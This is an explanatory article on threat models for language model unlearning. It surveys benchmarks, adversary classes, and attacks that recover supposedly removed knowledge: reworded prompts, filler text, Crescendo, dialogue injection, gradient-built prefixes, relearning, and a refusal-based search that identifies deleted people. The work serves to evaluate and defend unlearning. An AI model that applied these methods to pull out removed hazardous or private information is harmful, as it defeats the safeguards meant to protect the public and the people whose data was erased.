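# Adversary classes in threat models for language model unlearning

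## Unlearning claims and the attackers they face

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. A large language model's knowledge is spread across billions of numerical parameters, or weights. No weight corresponds to one fact, so a developer cannot delete a fact the way they would delete a row from a database. They could train a new model without the unwanted text, but few developers will pay to do that for each removal request. Most unlearning research therefore looks for cheaper ways to alter the existing model.

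Whether unlearning has worked depends on who tries to recover the knowledge. A model may give no useful answer in a chat window about a person whose information was targeted for removal, but give a full answer after someone with a copy of the model trains it a little further.

Unlearning was first studied as a way to comply with privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the first research to the difficulty of doing this once a model has been trained on the data. A second purpose is to remove copyrighted material. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025) cites the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. A third is to remove hazardous knowledge, since a developer may want a model that cannot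 help with a weapon or a cyberattack however the user asks.

Liu classes the first two as access revocation, where someone has a claim to take data back and may want proof that it is gone. Dangerous knowledge falls under model correction, where people will often accept a model that seems safe enough. For erasure requests, Liu suggests avoiding the technical problem by collecting the requests and satisfying them all at the next scheduled retraining.

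### Removal and suppression

An unlearning task starts from a forget set, the data or questions whose knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, those whose knowledge it should keep. The ideal result is a model trained from the start without the forget set. Ren and colleagues define the goal as minimizing the distance between *p*ᵤ, the unlearned model's distribution of answers, and *p*\*, the ideal model's distribution.

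Exact unlearning reaches the ideal by retraining without the deleted data. One scheme, SISA, splits the training data into N parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Deleting an item then requires retraining only the model that used it, which takes roughly 1/N of the computation of full retraining. Few developers would split a large language model this way, because these models gain so much from pooling data in one network. Approximate unlearning, the subject of nearly every unlearning experiment on language models, alters the existing model to imitate the ideal. It usually does this through further training (fine-tuning) that combines a penalty for retaining information from the forget set with a penalty for losing performance on the retain set.

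An approximate unlearning method can succeed either by removing knowledge from the weights or by suppressing it, so that it remains in the weights but does not show in the model's answers. An evaluator cannot tell removal from suppression by asking ordinary questions.

The case for unlearning hazardous knowledge depends on removing that knowledge from the model. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around this training with prompts called jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer because a jailbroken model can't reveal knowledge it lacks. This argument is much weaker if the method only suppresses the knowledge.

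Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it. Ren and colleagues hold that data protection law may demand removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression at the output. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, count hazardous knowledge among the threats against which only true forgetting is a meaningful defence, and conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they assume different attackers. Suppression may well be enough for a model that the public can reach only through a chat window, but it is a poor defence for one that anyone can download.

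### The methods

Gradient ascent is the oldest approach and the simplest. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. This quantity has no floor, and the push on the weights does not fade once the answer has become improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, watched the consequence: general performance fell quickly to zero and the model produced gibberish. They named this catastrophic collapse.

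Their own method, negative preference optimization or NPO, treats each forget-set answer as one that a human judge has rejected. It works with the ratio *r* between the answer's probability under the current model and its probability under the original, and minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The multiplier is 1 at the start, when *r* = 1, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the method eases off on what the model has already unlearned. Zhang and colleagues proved that the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent. NPO has a weakness of its own, which Shankar and colleagues describe as a squeezing effect: probabilities must sum to one, so what the method takes from the exact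 answer can flow to paraphrases of it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. The developer picks a random direction and trains the model so that, on hazardous text, the hidden states at a chosen layer move towards a large multiple of that direction. A second loss term keeps the hidden states on harmless text near their original values. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression by design, but gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal.

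ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model so that its next-word probabilities on the target topic resemble those it would give if prompted to write as a non-expert. Other loss terms preserve unrelated knowledge and keep the text fluent when the erased topic comes up. TAR (tampering attack resistance) is meant to resist attackers who retrain the weights. It repeatedly simulates such retraining during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still performs poorly on the hazardous material after the simulated attack.

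### TOFU and WMDP

Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (the forget set). Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning, and retraining without the forget set takes little enough compute to be practical. TOFU can therefore compare an unlearned model with one that never trained on the forgotten authors, which is the ideal result. It computes a truth ratio for each question (the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right one) and tests statistically whether the two models' ratios differ. None of the four baseline methods did well. NPO later gave reasonable results with half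 the authors in the forget set, whereas older methods had struggled to forget a tenth.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests real-world knowledge. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, chosen as publishable stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The material to forget is a separate body of papers and documents, and the developer does not train on the questions. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may know the facts but be unable to combine them into anything dangerous.

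In RMU's published results on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP's biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on its cybersecurity questions, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still compares its new method with RMU on WMDP.

No retrained model exists for comparison on WMDP. A score near 25% shows only that the model no longer does better than chance in the benchmark's multiple-choice format. The knowledge could have been removed or suppressed.

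### Stating the attacker

A threat model describes the attacker a defence should withstand. Its four parts are the attacker's goal, access to the system, prior knowledge, and budget of money, computing time or queries.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) gives an unusually full threat model. It considers two attackers who want the forgotten knowledge and know the model's general architecture. The first can only send prompts through an online service and read the text that comes back. The second has downloaded the unlearned weights and carries out a relearning attack, training the model on a small piece of the original forget set. This attacker is limited to one graphics processor, 400 training examples and 150 training steps. Neither attacker has the model from before unlearning.

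*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, observed that most unlearning papers did not specify the threat model under which their guarantee should hold. This is an informed judgement, not a count. The paper surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024, but it tallied their benchmarks, finding that 82% evaluated with forget and retain questions and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. The observation is still plausible, because a benchmark score looks complete without any mention of an attacker. The paper's own experiments make small changes to benchmark questions and assume the mildest attacker that Thaker, Hu and colleagues thought reasonable.

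Thaker and colleagues propose several things that a threat model should specify. One is whether the attacker can download the model's weights or only reach the model through a service, and whether the attacker can fine-tune it. Another is the behaviour of the API, the interface through which programs query a hosted model. It may return only text or also the probabilities behind the text, it may limit the number of queries, and it may answer a repeated question identically or with random variation. A third is whether the attacker can still access versions from before unlearning and compare them with the current one. They also list the kinds of question an attacker will ask, from innocent ones to deliberately corrupted strings, though they remark that a provider can more realistically restrict access to weights than what people type.

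More recent papers name their attackers, often with labels from computer security. A black-box attacker can only query the model, a white-box attacker sees everything inside it, and a grey-box attacker falls between. These labels are too coarse for unlearning, and papers apply them to relearning in different ways. Yan and colleagues treat relearning as a white-box attack. Shankar and colleagues list it under grey-box attackers, who know something of the model's structure or history. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that relearning attacks often assume a black-box setting in which the attacker can still fine-tune the model. All three usages are defensible, since some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they never release, but a claim that a method "resists black-box attacks" does not tell readers whether relearning was among them.

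Unlearning claims are clearer when they specify an adversary class, a group of attackers with the same access and prior knowledge. An attack is admissible for a class if its members could carry it out with that access and knowledge. For example, compressing a model's weights to low-precision numbers can recover forgotten material. This attack requires access to the weights, so it is not admissible for attackers who can only chat with the model, and its success would not refute a claim about them.

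Resistance to attackers who can only query a model does not support a claim about attackers who can train it. *BLADE* (2026), which presents an unlearning method, reports resilience against four kinds of query-based attack on TOFU but weaker performance once the attacker can fine-tune on the forget data. Thaker and colleagues also saw the opposite fault in some researchers' recommendation to run every known attack against every method, including methods designed for a weaker attacker.

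### Measuring recovery

Experiments use different models and benchmarks, so a common scale helps. The recovery fraction is the share of the lost score that an attack restores:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{score after attack} - \text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after unlearning}}$$

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 65% of a set of questions correctly before unlearning, 30% after unlearning and 51% after an attack. Unlearning lowered its accuracy by 35 points and the attack restored 21 of them, so the recovery fraction is 21/35, or 0.6. A fraction of 0 means the attack restored none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means it restored all of it.

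The recovery fraction can mislead when it is reported without the raw scores. Suppose a weaker method had lowered the same model's score only to 45%, and an attack again raised it to 51%. The recovery fraction would then be 6/20, or 0.3, which looks like better resistance, but the attacker ends up with an equally capable model. When unlearning has barely lowered the score, the denominator is so small that a point or two of noise changes the fraction substantially.

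### Five classes of attacker

Chat users send prompts to a hosted model, which runs on its provider's machines, and read the replies. Some use an API that also returns probabilities. The class includes people who ask in ordinary language and people who search systematically for a prompt that works. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) allows only attackers who ask in ordinary language.

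Customers of fine-tuning services also use a hosted model, but they can upload training examples and have the provider train a private copy on them. They can query the copy but never see its weights. Li and colleagues already counted harmful fine-tuning through an API among the threats to closed models.

Attackers with open weights have the unlearned model's parameters on their own hardware, where no provider is monitoring them. They can inspect the model's hidden states, edit or compress it, and train it for as long as they can pay for computing time.

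Insiders can access the pre-unlearning model as well as the unlearned one. Some studies assume there are no such attackers. For example, *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which covers image and other classifiers, assumes that the operator takes the original model offline as soon as the update is done. That assumption can fail when the unlearning targets hazardous knowledge, because the operator may keep the original model on purpose. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and keeping the unrestricted one for approved users such as security professionals.

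The last class is the unlearned model reasoning on its own, which is an attacker only in an extended sense. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer, and there it may reconstruct a deleted fact from facts the developer chose to keep. This can happen even if the user was not seeking the deleted fact. The model's access is whatever knowledge unlearning left in place, and its budget is the length of the trace.

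## Chat users who reword their questions

Chat users may know the subject they are asking about, but they don't know the answer, or there would be nothing to recover. Many are not attackers, but people asking an honest question that happens to be worded differently from the ones the developer used to check the unlearning.

### Honest questions in another form

Thaker and colleagues designed their altered benchmarks around this honest user. They allowed only coherent English questions on the benchmark's subject, and ruled out nonsense strings and automated searches for a prompt that works.

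The TOFU test joined two existing questions into one prompt, the first about an author in the forget set and the second about an author in the retain set. A model retrained without the first author made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, which is the ideal. The unlearned models tended to handle both halves the same way. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. ECO relies on a classifier to recognise forget-set questions, but the classifier let the example prompt through and the model answered both halves in full. Over the whole test, these two methods erred mostly by refusing too much, including questions about authors the model was supposed to remember. Gradient ascent's score stayed steady, though it had started lower.

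Their change to WMDP was smaller still. In the safe MMLU questions that serve as its retain set, they replaced one wrong option with a term that appears often in the material to be forgotten, and left the right option where it was. The original Zephyr-7B generally scored a little higher after the swap, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU version lost about 28 points across MMLU, falling to near chance. RMU seems to react to vocabulary, since a single term typical of the forgotten material can make the model get a harmless question wrong.

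Neither test shows much forgotten knowledge coming back. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* provides better evidence of this with a new benchmark called ORT. The benchmark asks about 200 real, well-known people in four forms: a direct question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model must spell out one character at a time. It measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The table shows how much unlearning reduced that probability for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

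| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Direct preference optimization | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |

The first two methods train the model on pairs of questions and refusals, so they work best on direct questions and have almost no effect on multiple-choice ones. Gradient ascent and NPO train on running text and lower the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up the answer. Their effect carries over well to fill-in-the-blank questions, where the answer uses the same tokens, but poorly to questions where the answer is the letter B or a name spelled out in single characters, because the training didn't target those tokens.

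Guessing alone would keep the multiple-choice probability above zero, but rejection tuning lowered it only from 71.5% to 67.4%. To use this format, a chat user must already have the right answer among their options, so the model can only confirm a suspicion. For someone checking a rumour about a private person, confirmation may be enough.

The paper's own method, ROCR, edits one layer so that the model treats the name of the person to be forgotten as someone else's. It beat the other four methods in every column for this model, but cut the multiple-choice probability by only 25%.

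### Rewording questions on purpose

Some users will deliberately try different wordings. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods against this in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, using WMDP's biology questions. They recast each question as a conversation or a poem, translated it, removed its technical terms or replaced them with variables, and put filler text in English, Latin or Hindi in front of it.

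Most of the rewording failed. RMU's accuracy stayed near chance under every rewording, including those without technical terms, so users could not easily exploit its sensitivity to vocabulary. TAR and three other methods also resisted rewording, but all four did worse than their original models on a short general-knowledge test, so some of their resistance may be due to a general loss of ability.

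ELM was the exception. After unlearning with ELM, Zephyr-7B answered about 30% of the original questions correctly, but 57.3% when Hindi filler came first. It scored 66.5% before unlearning, so the recovery fraction is about 0.75. The filler contains no biology, so the answers must have come from the model. Jang and colleagues suggest that the filler may disrupt the patterns that ELM learned to suppress, but they do not establish the cause.

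Jang and colleagues also checked whether a model might know the answer but fail to give it in the expected format. Only 40% of RMU's replies were a bare A, B, C or D, and about 40% of those were right. The rest were explanations, refusals or gibberish. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four letters and took the highest as its answer. Accuracy measured this way closely tracked accuracy in the text, so bad formatting was not hiding many correct answers. A chat user could repeat this check only if the provider's API returns probabilities.

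### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

The most recent large test of prompting is *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues compared six unlearning methods and then attacked four of them. Microsoft Research announced the work in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors, then applied each of the six unlearning methods to the resulting model. Two of the methods change only the prompt. SPUL adds learned vectors to it, and ICUL adds examples that include a wrong answer to the question. The other four, NPO, RMU, SimNPO and AltPO, change the model's weights. SimNPO is a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model, and AltPO penalises the true answer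 and rewards a plausible false one.

The first comparison used forget quality, the p-value of TOFU's statistical test. A value near 1 means the test detected no difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one. The two prompt-based methods fell to 0.001 and 0.006 when the forget set grew to 20 authors. Gupta and colleagues saw little point in attacking methods that had already failed.

They attacked the other four on the smallest forget set, which has two authors and 40 questions. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. It worked in eight styles, which the study calls attack suites:

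- role-play
- a claim of authority or academic purpose
- a fake system instruction
- a direct question
- a hypothetical framing
- multiple choice
- a request for structured reasoning
- a passage for the model to complete

Forty questions in each of eight suites gave 320 replies per method. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU to act as judge, compared each reply with the reference answer and scored the leak from 0 to 1. A score above 0.2 counted as a success, so a reply that leaked only a fragment of the answer could count.

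| Method | Forget quality | Success, direct question | Success, multiple choice | Success, average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO has nearly perfect forget quality, yet attacks succeed against it almost as often as against a model that has had no unlearning. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a method can do well on clean questions and still fail under strategic prompting.

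The table supports a slightly different conclusion, that strategic prompting can't be the main reason for the gap between the two scores. For NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, the direct question worked better than the average of all eight suites. That question is hardly an attack, since it asks the model to draw on its training data and give the full factual answer. The scores also measure different things, because forget quality compares the probabilities that a model assigns to right and wrong answers somebody else has written, while the attack rate is based on text the model writes itself. With only 40 questions, the statistical test could also miss a sizeable difference.

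*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the attack loop, tested a smaller Llama model that had to forget 20 TOFU authors. An attacker model wrote 1,500 prompts for a question, kept the best and refined them over four more rounds, for up to 4,220 prompts in all. Plain questions drew the forgotten answer from SimNPO 2% of the time and from RMU 0.25% of the time. The full search raised these figures to 60% and 16.5%. RMU was among the most resistant methods in this experiment but the least resistant in the Microsoft and Massachusetts one, where something close to a plain question succeeded more than 80% of the time.

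The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because they used different models, forget sets and judges. But a stronger attack can't explain the higher numbers, because Rybak and colleagues had the larger budget. Either the three-billion-parameter models had barely stopped producing the forgotten answers, or the judge counted too many answers as leaks, and there is some evidence for both.

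Some of the leaks are certainly real, because the replies contain details too specific to guess. One AltPO reply gave the exact literary prize that TOFU's creators had assigned to an author, and one NPO reply reproduced a long reference sentence word for word. But when one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand without seeing the scores, the judge's verdict was right in only seven cases. In one of the errors, the judge gave 0.74 to a SimNPO reply that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer is a florist and a game developer. The study also validates the judge against ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording two texts share in the same order, and finds a correlation of 0.92. This correlation is less reassuring than it seems, because a false reply can share most of its wording with the correct answer. The reply about the parents shares 11 of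 the reference answer's 14 words.

The study lacks an attack success rate for a model that never saw the two authors, and some answers are easy to guess. The paper's main example of a leak is the birthplace of an author whose surname is Al-Kuwaiti, and the answer is Kuwait City. Another success is saying that this author, whose first name is Basil, is male. Guessing probably doesn't explain all the leaks, since the same questions should then leak whatever the method, and the leak scores of different methods correlate only weakly (between −0.02 and 0.29). However, an erratic judge would also weaken those correlations. Running the eight suites on a model retrained without the two authors would show how much guessing contributes.

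The researchers also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked each once, without any revision. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) crossed the threshold, which this time was a ROUGE-L score of 0.3. The different threshold makes the result hard to compare with the English attacks. A correct reply in Arabic would share no wording with an English reference answer, so the zeros for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese may be weak evidence of what the model remembers. Thresholds also vary between papers, so their attack rates can't be used to rank unlearning methods. In its jailbreak test on TOFU, for example, *BLADE* counts a reply as a leak only if its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.5.

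### When the prompt supplies the answer

A successful attack is evidence about a model only if the information came from the model, and the easiest mistake is to include the answer in the prompt.

One of the ten replies that the Massachusetts researchers checked by hand comes close to this. The question was about one way an author's LGBTQ+ identity has influenced his work. RMU's reply was that he explores LGBTQ+ themes and uses diverse characters, and both the judge and the human annotator accepted it as a partial leak. A model trained on no text about the author could have written the same reply from the question alone.

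Automated attacks carry more risk, because the model that writes the prompts may have access to the answer. In Rybak and colleagues' design, the attacker model is given the hidden answer each time it revises a prompt. A developer testing their own model can reasonably do this, but a chat user can't, so the search can't be used for this class as it stands. A chat user who stumbled on one of the successful prompts would still have to pick out the true reply from the false ones. When Rybak and colleagues drew 1,000 replies to each question from SimNPO, the forgotten answer appeared at least once for 45% of the questions, but someone who doesn't know the answer gains little from a list of 1,000 candidates.

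Their results on WMDP need the same caution. On multiple-choice questions, the attacker model receives the probability of every option and searches for wording that raises the right one. A question counts as broken once any prompt succeeds. On a model trained to reply that it doesn't know, the success rate on 100 biology questions rose from 32% to 93%. With four options and thousands of attempts, some wording may well make a model choose the right letter even if it lacks the knowledge behind the answer.

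Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, left the PAIR attack out of their results because its prompts could give away the answer. In PAIR, one model writes a prompt, another scores the reply, and the process repeats until a prompt works, often within 20 attempts. At first the attacker model stated the correct fact in its introduction to the question, which the researchers caught by checking whether the reply repeated something from the prompt. The attacker model then wrote introductions that didn't state the answer but gave background pointing towards the right option. The researchers found no reliable way to screen out these hints.

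*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of this problem. A soft token is a vector of numbers fed to the model in place of a word, and an attacker with the weights can tune it until the model produces a chosen text. Chat users can't use this attack because they can send only words, but it shows how a test without a control can mislead. On Llama 2, about three soft tokens were enough to make models that had undergone unlearning produce TOFU answers, and about three were also enough for the original model, which had never seen TOFU. A single soft token could produce 150 random characters that no model had memorised, so the information was in the tokens rather than the models.

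The same control works for ordinary prompts. Researchers can run the attack on a model that never had the knowledge and measure how often it succeeds. WMDP has no such model, so researchers have to inspect the prompts for information that gives away the answer. Hindi filler passes that inspection easily, but a paragraph of background written by a model that knows the answer does not.

### Attacks that a chat user can run on WMDP

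Diamant and colleagues discarded PAIR and kept three attacks for WMDP++, their extension of WMDP. Its worst-case score is the highest accuracy that any of the three achieves. Llama-3-8B scored 69.1% on biology before unlearning. On direct questions, it scored 25.0% after RMU and 26.1% after SimNPO. The worst-case scores were 28.1% for RMU and 60.1% for SimNPO, which correspond to recovery fractions of about 0.07 and 0.79. Diamant and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU erases knowledge far more robustly than SimNPO.

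The whole difference comes from one attack, an enhanced version of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It builds a prefix token by token so that the unlearned model's hidden states come to resemble those of the original model. Finding such a prefix requires the weights of both models, which a chat user doesn't have. The other two attacks need only prompts. Dialogue injection places the question after an invented conversation in which the assistant has already agreed to answer everything. The user must be able to write the assistant's turns, which many APIs allow but most chat windows don't. Crescendo leads up to the question over several turns, which any chat user can type.

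| Biology accuracy | Direct | Dialogue injection | Crescendo | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 36.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 26.6% | 45.8% | 54.1% | 49.3% |

The two methods on Llama-3-8B appear equally good against chat users, but the evidence is thin. A score of exactly 24.67% recurs across different methods and prompts, as it would if the models were picking the same letter for every question. If a prompt has that effect, the resulting score is little guide to how the model would respond to a better prompt.

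The gradient result also matters indirectly for chat users, because the prefix consists of ordinary tokens and Diamant and colleagues put the same one in front of every question. Someone with the weights could find a prefix and publish it, and anybody could then paste it into a chat window. A provider that keeps both sets of weights private is much better protected, unless a prefix found on another model also works on the provider's model.

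ELM on Zephyr-7B fails against attackers with no special access. Crescendo restored about 70% of the lost accuracy. A simpler method, putting a few safe school and college biology questions and their answers before the question, did slightly better and raised accuracy to 55.8%. This is close to the 57.3% that Jang and colleagues got with Hindi filler. All three methods put something before the question but have little else in common, so ELM's training may work mainly on questions that stand alone. The weakness is smaller on Llama-3-8B, where the same biology questions raised ELM's accuracy only from 33.2% to 39.1%.

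Making a model resist reworded questions also makes it less useful to honest users, and MMLU scores mostly don't reflect this loss. Diamant and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe, expert-level questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, all close to the unlearned topics. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. RMU again lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only about one point, but the model's accuracy on the safe biology questions fell from 98% to 47%.

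The damage was worse on Llama-3-8B. RMU lowered accuracy on the safe biology questions from 100% to 26%, roughly what guessing would give, and on MMLU from 60% to 40%. A model that has lost most of its biology has little left to leak, which makes RMU's worst-case score somewhat less impressive. But the damage alone doesn't explain that score, because SimNPO did about as much (29% on the safe questions and 37% on MMLU) and the gradient attack still recovered most of what the model was meant to forget.

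ELM on Zephyr-7B hid safe knowledge along with the hazardous. The model's accuracy on the safe biology questions was 28% when they were asked alone and 93% when other safe questions and answers came first. Putting safe questions and answers first also raised its accuracy on the WMDP questions from 27% to 47%. A biology student who asks a bare question will usually get a wrong answer from this model, but any user can recover nearly all of the safe material and some of the hazardous material by pasting in a few worked examples.

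## Chat users who search for what was deleted

In the rewording attacks, the attacker starts with a forgotten question and looks for its answer. Many outsiders would not know the question, because providers have little reason to publish their forget sets. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat user who tries to discover the forgotten questions and may never learn any of the answers.

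This user can send any text to a hosted model and read its replies, up to a fixed number of queries. They lack the forget set, the model's weights and output probabilities, the pre-unlearning model, and any details of how the provider carried out the unlearning. But they have the retain set's questions, which also mention the forgotten person or company. Au and colleagues justify this by pointing out that everyone has public as well as private information, and that erasure usually covers only the private part. However, the questions give the attacker a complete list of names whose information may have been deleted. A real chat user would have to assemble that list, which is easy for a company's directors and much harder for a hospital's patients.

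### How refusals give away the subject

The attacker looks for refusals, because some unlearning methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the model to refuse. LUNAR shifts the model's hidden states on questions about the deleted material towards the states it has when it lacks the answer to a question. NPO doesn't specify what the model should reply instead, but the NPO models in these experiments also refused often enough for the attack to work. If a model answers questions about 200 people but keeps declining questions about one more, the attacker can single out that person from the refusals.

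A single refusal is weak evidence of deletion, though, because models refuse questions for other reasons and unlearning also affects related facts. A model that has unlearned a deal between companies X and Y may also refuse questions about X and Z. The attacker therefore needs repeated evidence, without using too many queries on names that aren't part of the deleted facts.

The method, Targeted Active Search (TAS), first turns the retained questions into templates by replacing each name with a blank, and adds the names to a list of suspects. It then fills the templates with names, sends the questions and checks each reply for signs of refusal. Each name has a suspicion score of α/(α + β), where α and β both start at 1. For questions about one name, a refusal adds 4 to α and an answer adds 1 to β. Refusals count for more because the model rarely refuses questions about people it has not unlearned.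 A name with two refusals and one answer scores 9/11, or about 0.82, while a name with three answers scores 1/5. Each refusal also counts against its template, since a question that the model refuses for nearly everyone is weak evidence that any particular person was deleted.

The attacker uses up to a fifth of the budget to spread questions across the whole list, and most of the rest on names that look suspicious or have hardly been tested. The last tenth is for asking the same questions about each of the leading suspects, which separates the forgotten name from neighbours affected by the spillover. The attacker then puts the forgotten name into every template and keeps the questions the model refuses as the reconstructed forgotten questions.

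An invented example shows how searching in stages reduces the number of queries. Suppose a clinic's assistant was trained on data about 50 patients, and a user has 20 question templates. Filling every template with every name takes 1,000 queries. The model refuses three quarters of questions about the one patient it has unlearned, but only one in 20 about anyone else. The user first asks two questions about each patient, which takes 100 queries. The unlearned patient has a 15 in 16 chance of drawing at least one refusal, and about five of the others will do so by chance. The user then asks eight more questions about each of these six people, which takes 48 queries. The unlearned patient should draw about six refusals and each of the others fewer than one. Putting the unlearned patient's name into all 20 templates brings the total to 168 queries, 83% fewer than the full 1,000.

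### What the search recovered

Au and colleagues tested TAS on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, each unlearned with DPO, NPO and LUNAR. Besides TOFU, they used DUSK, in which the forget and retain sets share some knowledge, and PISTOL, which covers relations between pairs of invented companies. TAS identified the right name or pair in every run on all three datasets. The recovery figures in the table are for the full budget.

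| Dataset | Possible queries | Full budget | Queries with early stopping | Share of forgotten questions recovered | Share of reconstructed questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 1,278 | 500 | 285 | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 18,216 | 1,000 | 868 | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 804,138 | 5,000 | 2,488 | 87% | 58% |

Early stopping ends the search once one candidate is far enough ahead of the others. It works only if the attacker knows that the model has unlearned only one name or pair.

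The perfect identification rate is less general than it sounds, because all 27 runs on a dataset had the same target name or pair. A further test with two forgotten names at a time partly eases this concern. The two true names ranked highest in all 36 runs on DUSK and TOFU, but the attacker returned the right number of names in only 26. A standard search algorithm called UCB, given the full budget, also found the single target in 85% to 93% of runs, so the vulnerability doesn't depend on one method.

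The largest saving, 99.7% on TOFU, is so high in large part because it is measured against all 804,138 possible queries. These combine 223 names with 3,606 wordings, many of which mean the same thing. Before searching, TAS uses a language model to merge the wordings into 74 templates, then keeps the 30 that call for a short factual answer. That leaves 6,690 combinations, and TAS's 2,488 queries are 37% of them. The search itself still helps. With all 3,606 wordings and a budget of 5,000 queries, TAS found the author every time on both Llama models and half the time on Gemma.

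"Recovered" is also used loosely here, because a language model judge accepted any two questions about the same person and topic as a match. For example, "When was Jaime Vasquez born?" counted as recovering a question about whether the details of his birth are documented. The attacker learns roughly what the provider removed, which is often the sensitive part.

Ordinary unlearning scores do not detect this. On PISTOL, the NPO models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, which is the best possible score, but TAS still recovered 96% of the forgotten questions.

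### When the deletion is itself sensitive

Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers questions about the patient's other care but refuses those about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests the link. A legal assistant that refuses only questions about one company acquiring another could reveal a confidential takeover. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) point out more generally in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that a successful deletion request is evidence that the data was there and that somebody wanted it removed.

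The danger is greatest for a model that has detailed information about a closed group of people. A general chatbot asked about a thousand private individuals should reply that it has no information about nearly all of them, so one more refusal would hardly stand out. TAS has not been tested in that setting, because all of its suspects come from the retain set.

Concealing what was deleted matters much less when the topic is public. A developer that removes hazardous biology will probably announce it, and someone who discovers that the model declines such questions learns nothing private. Outsiders can find out which broad topics a model refuses anyway. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports finding 31 of one model's 36 refused topics within 1,000 prompts.

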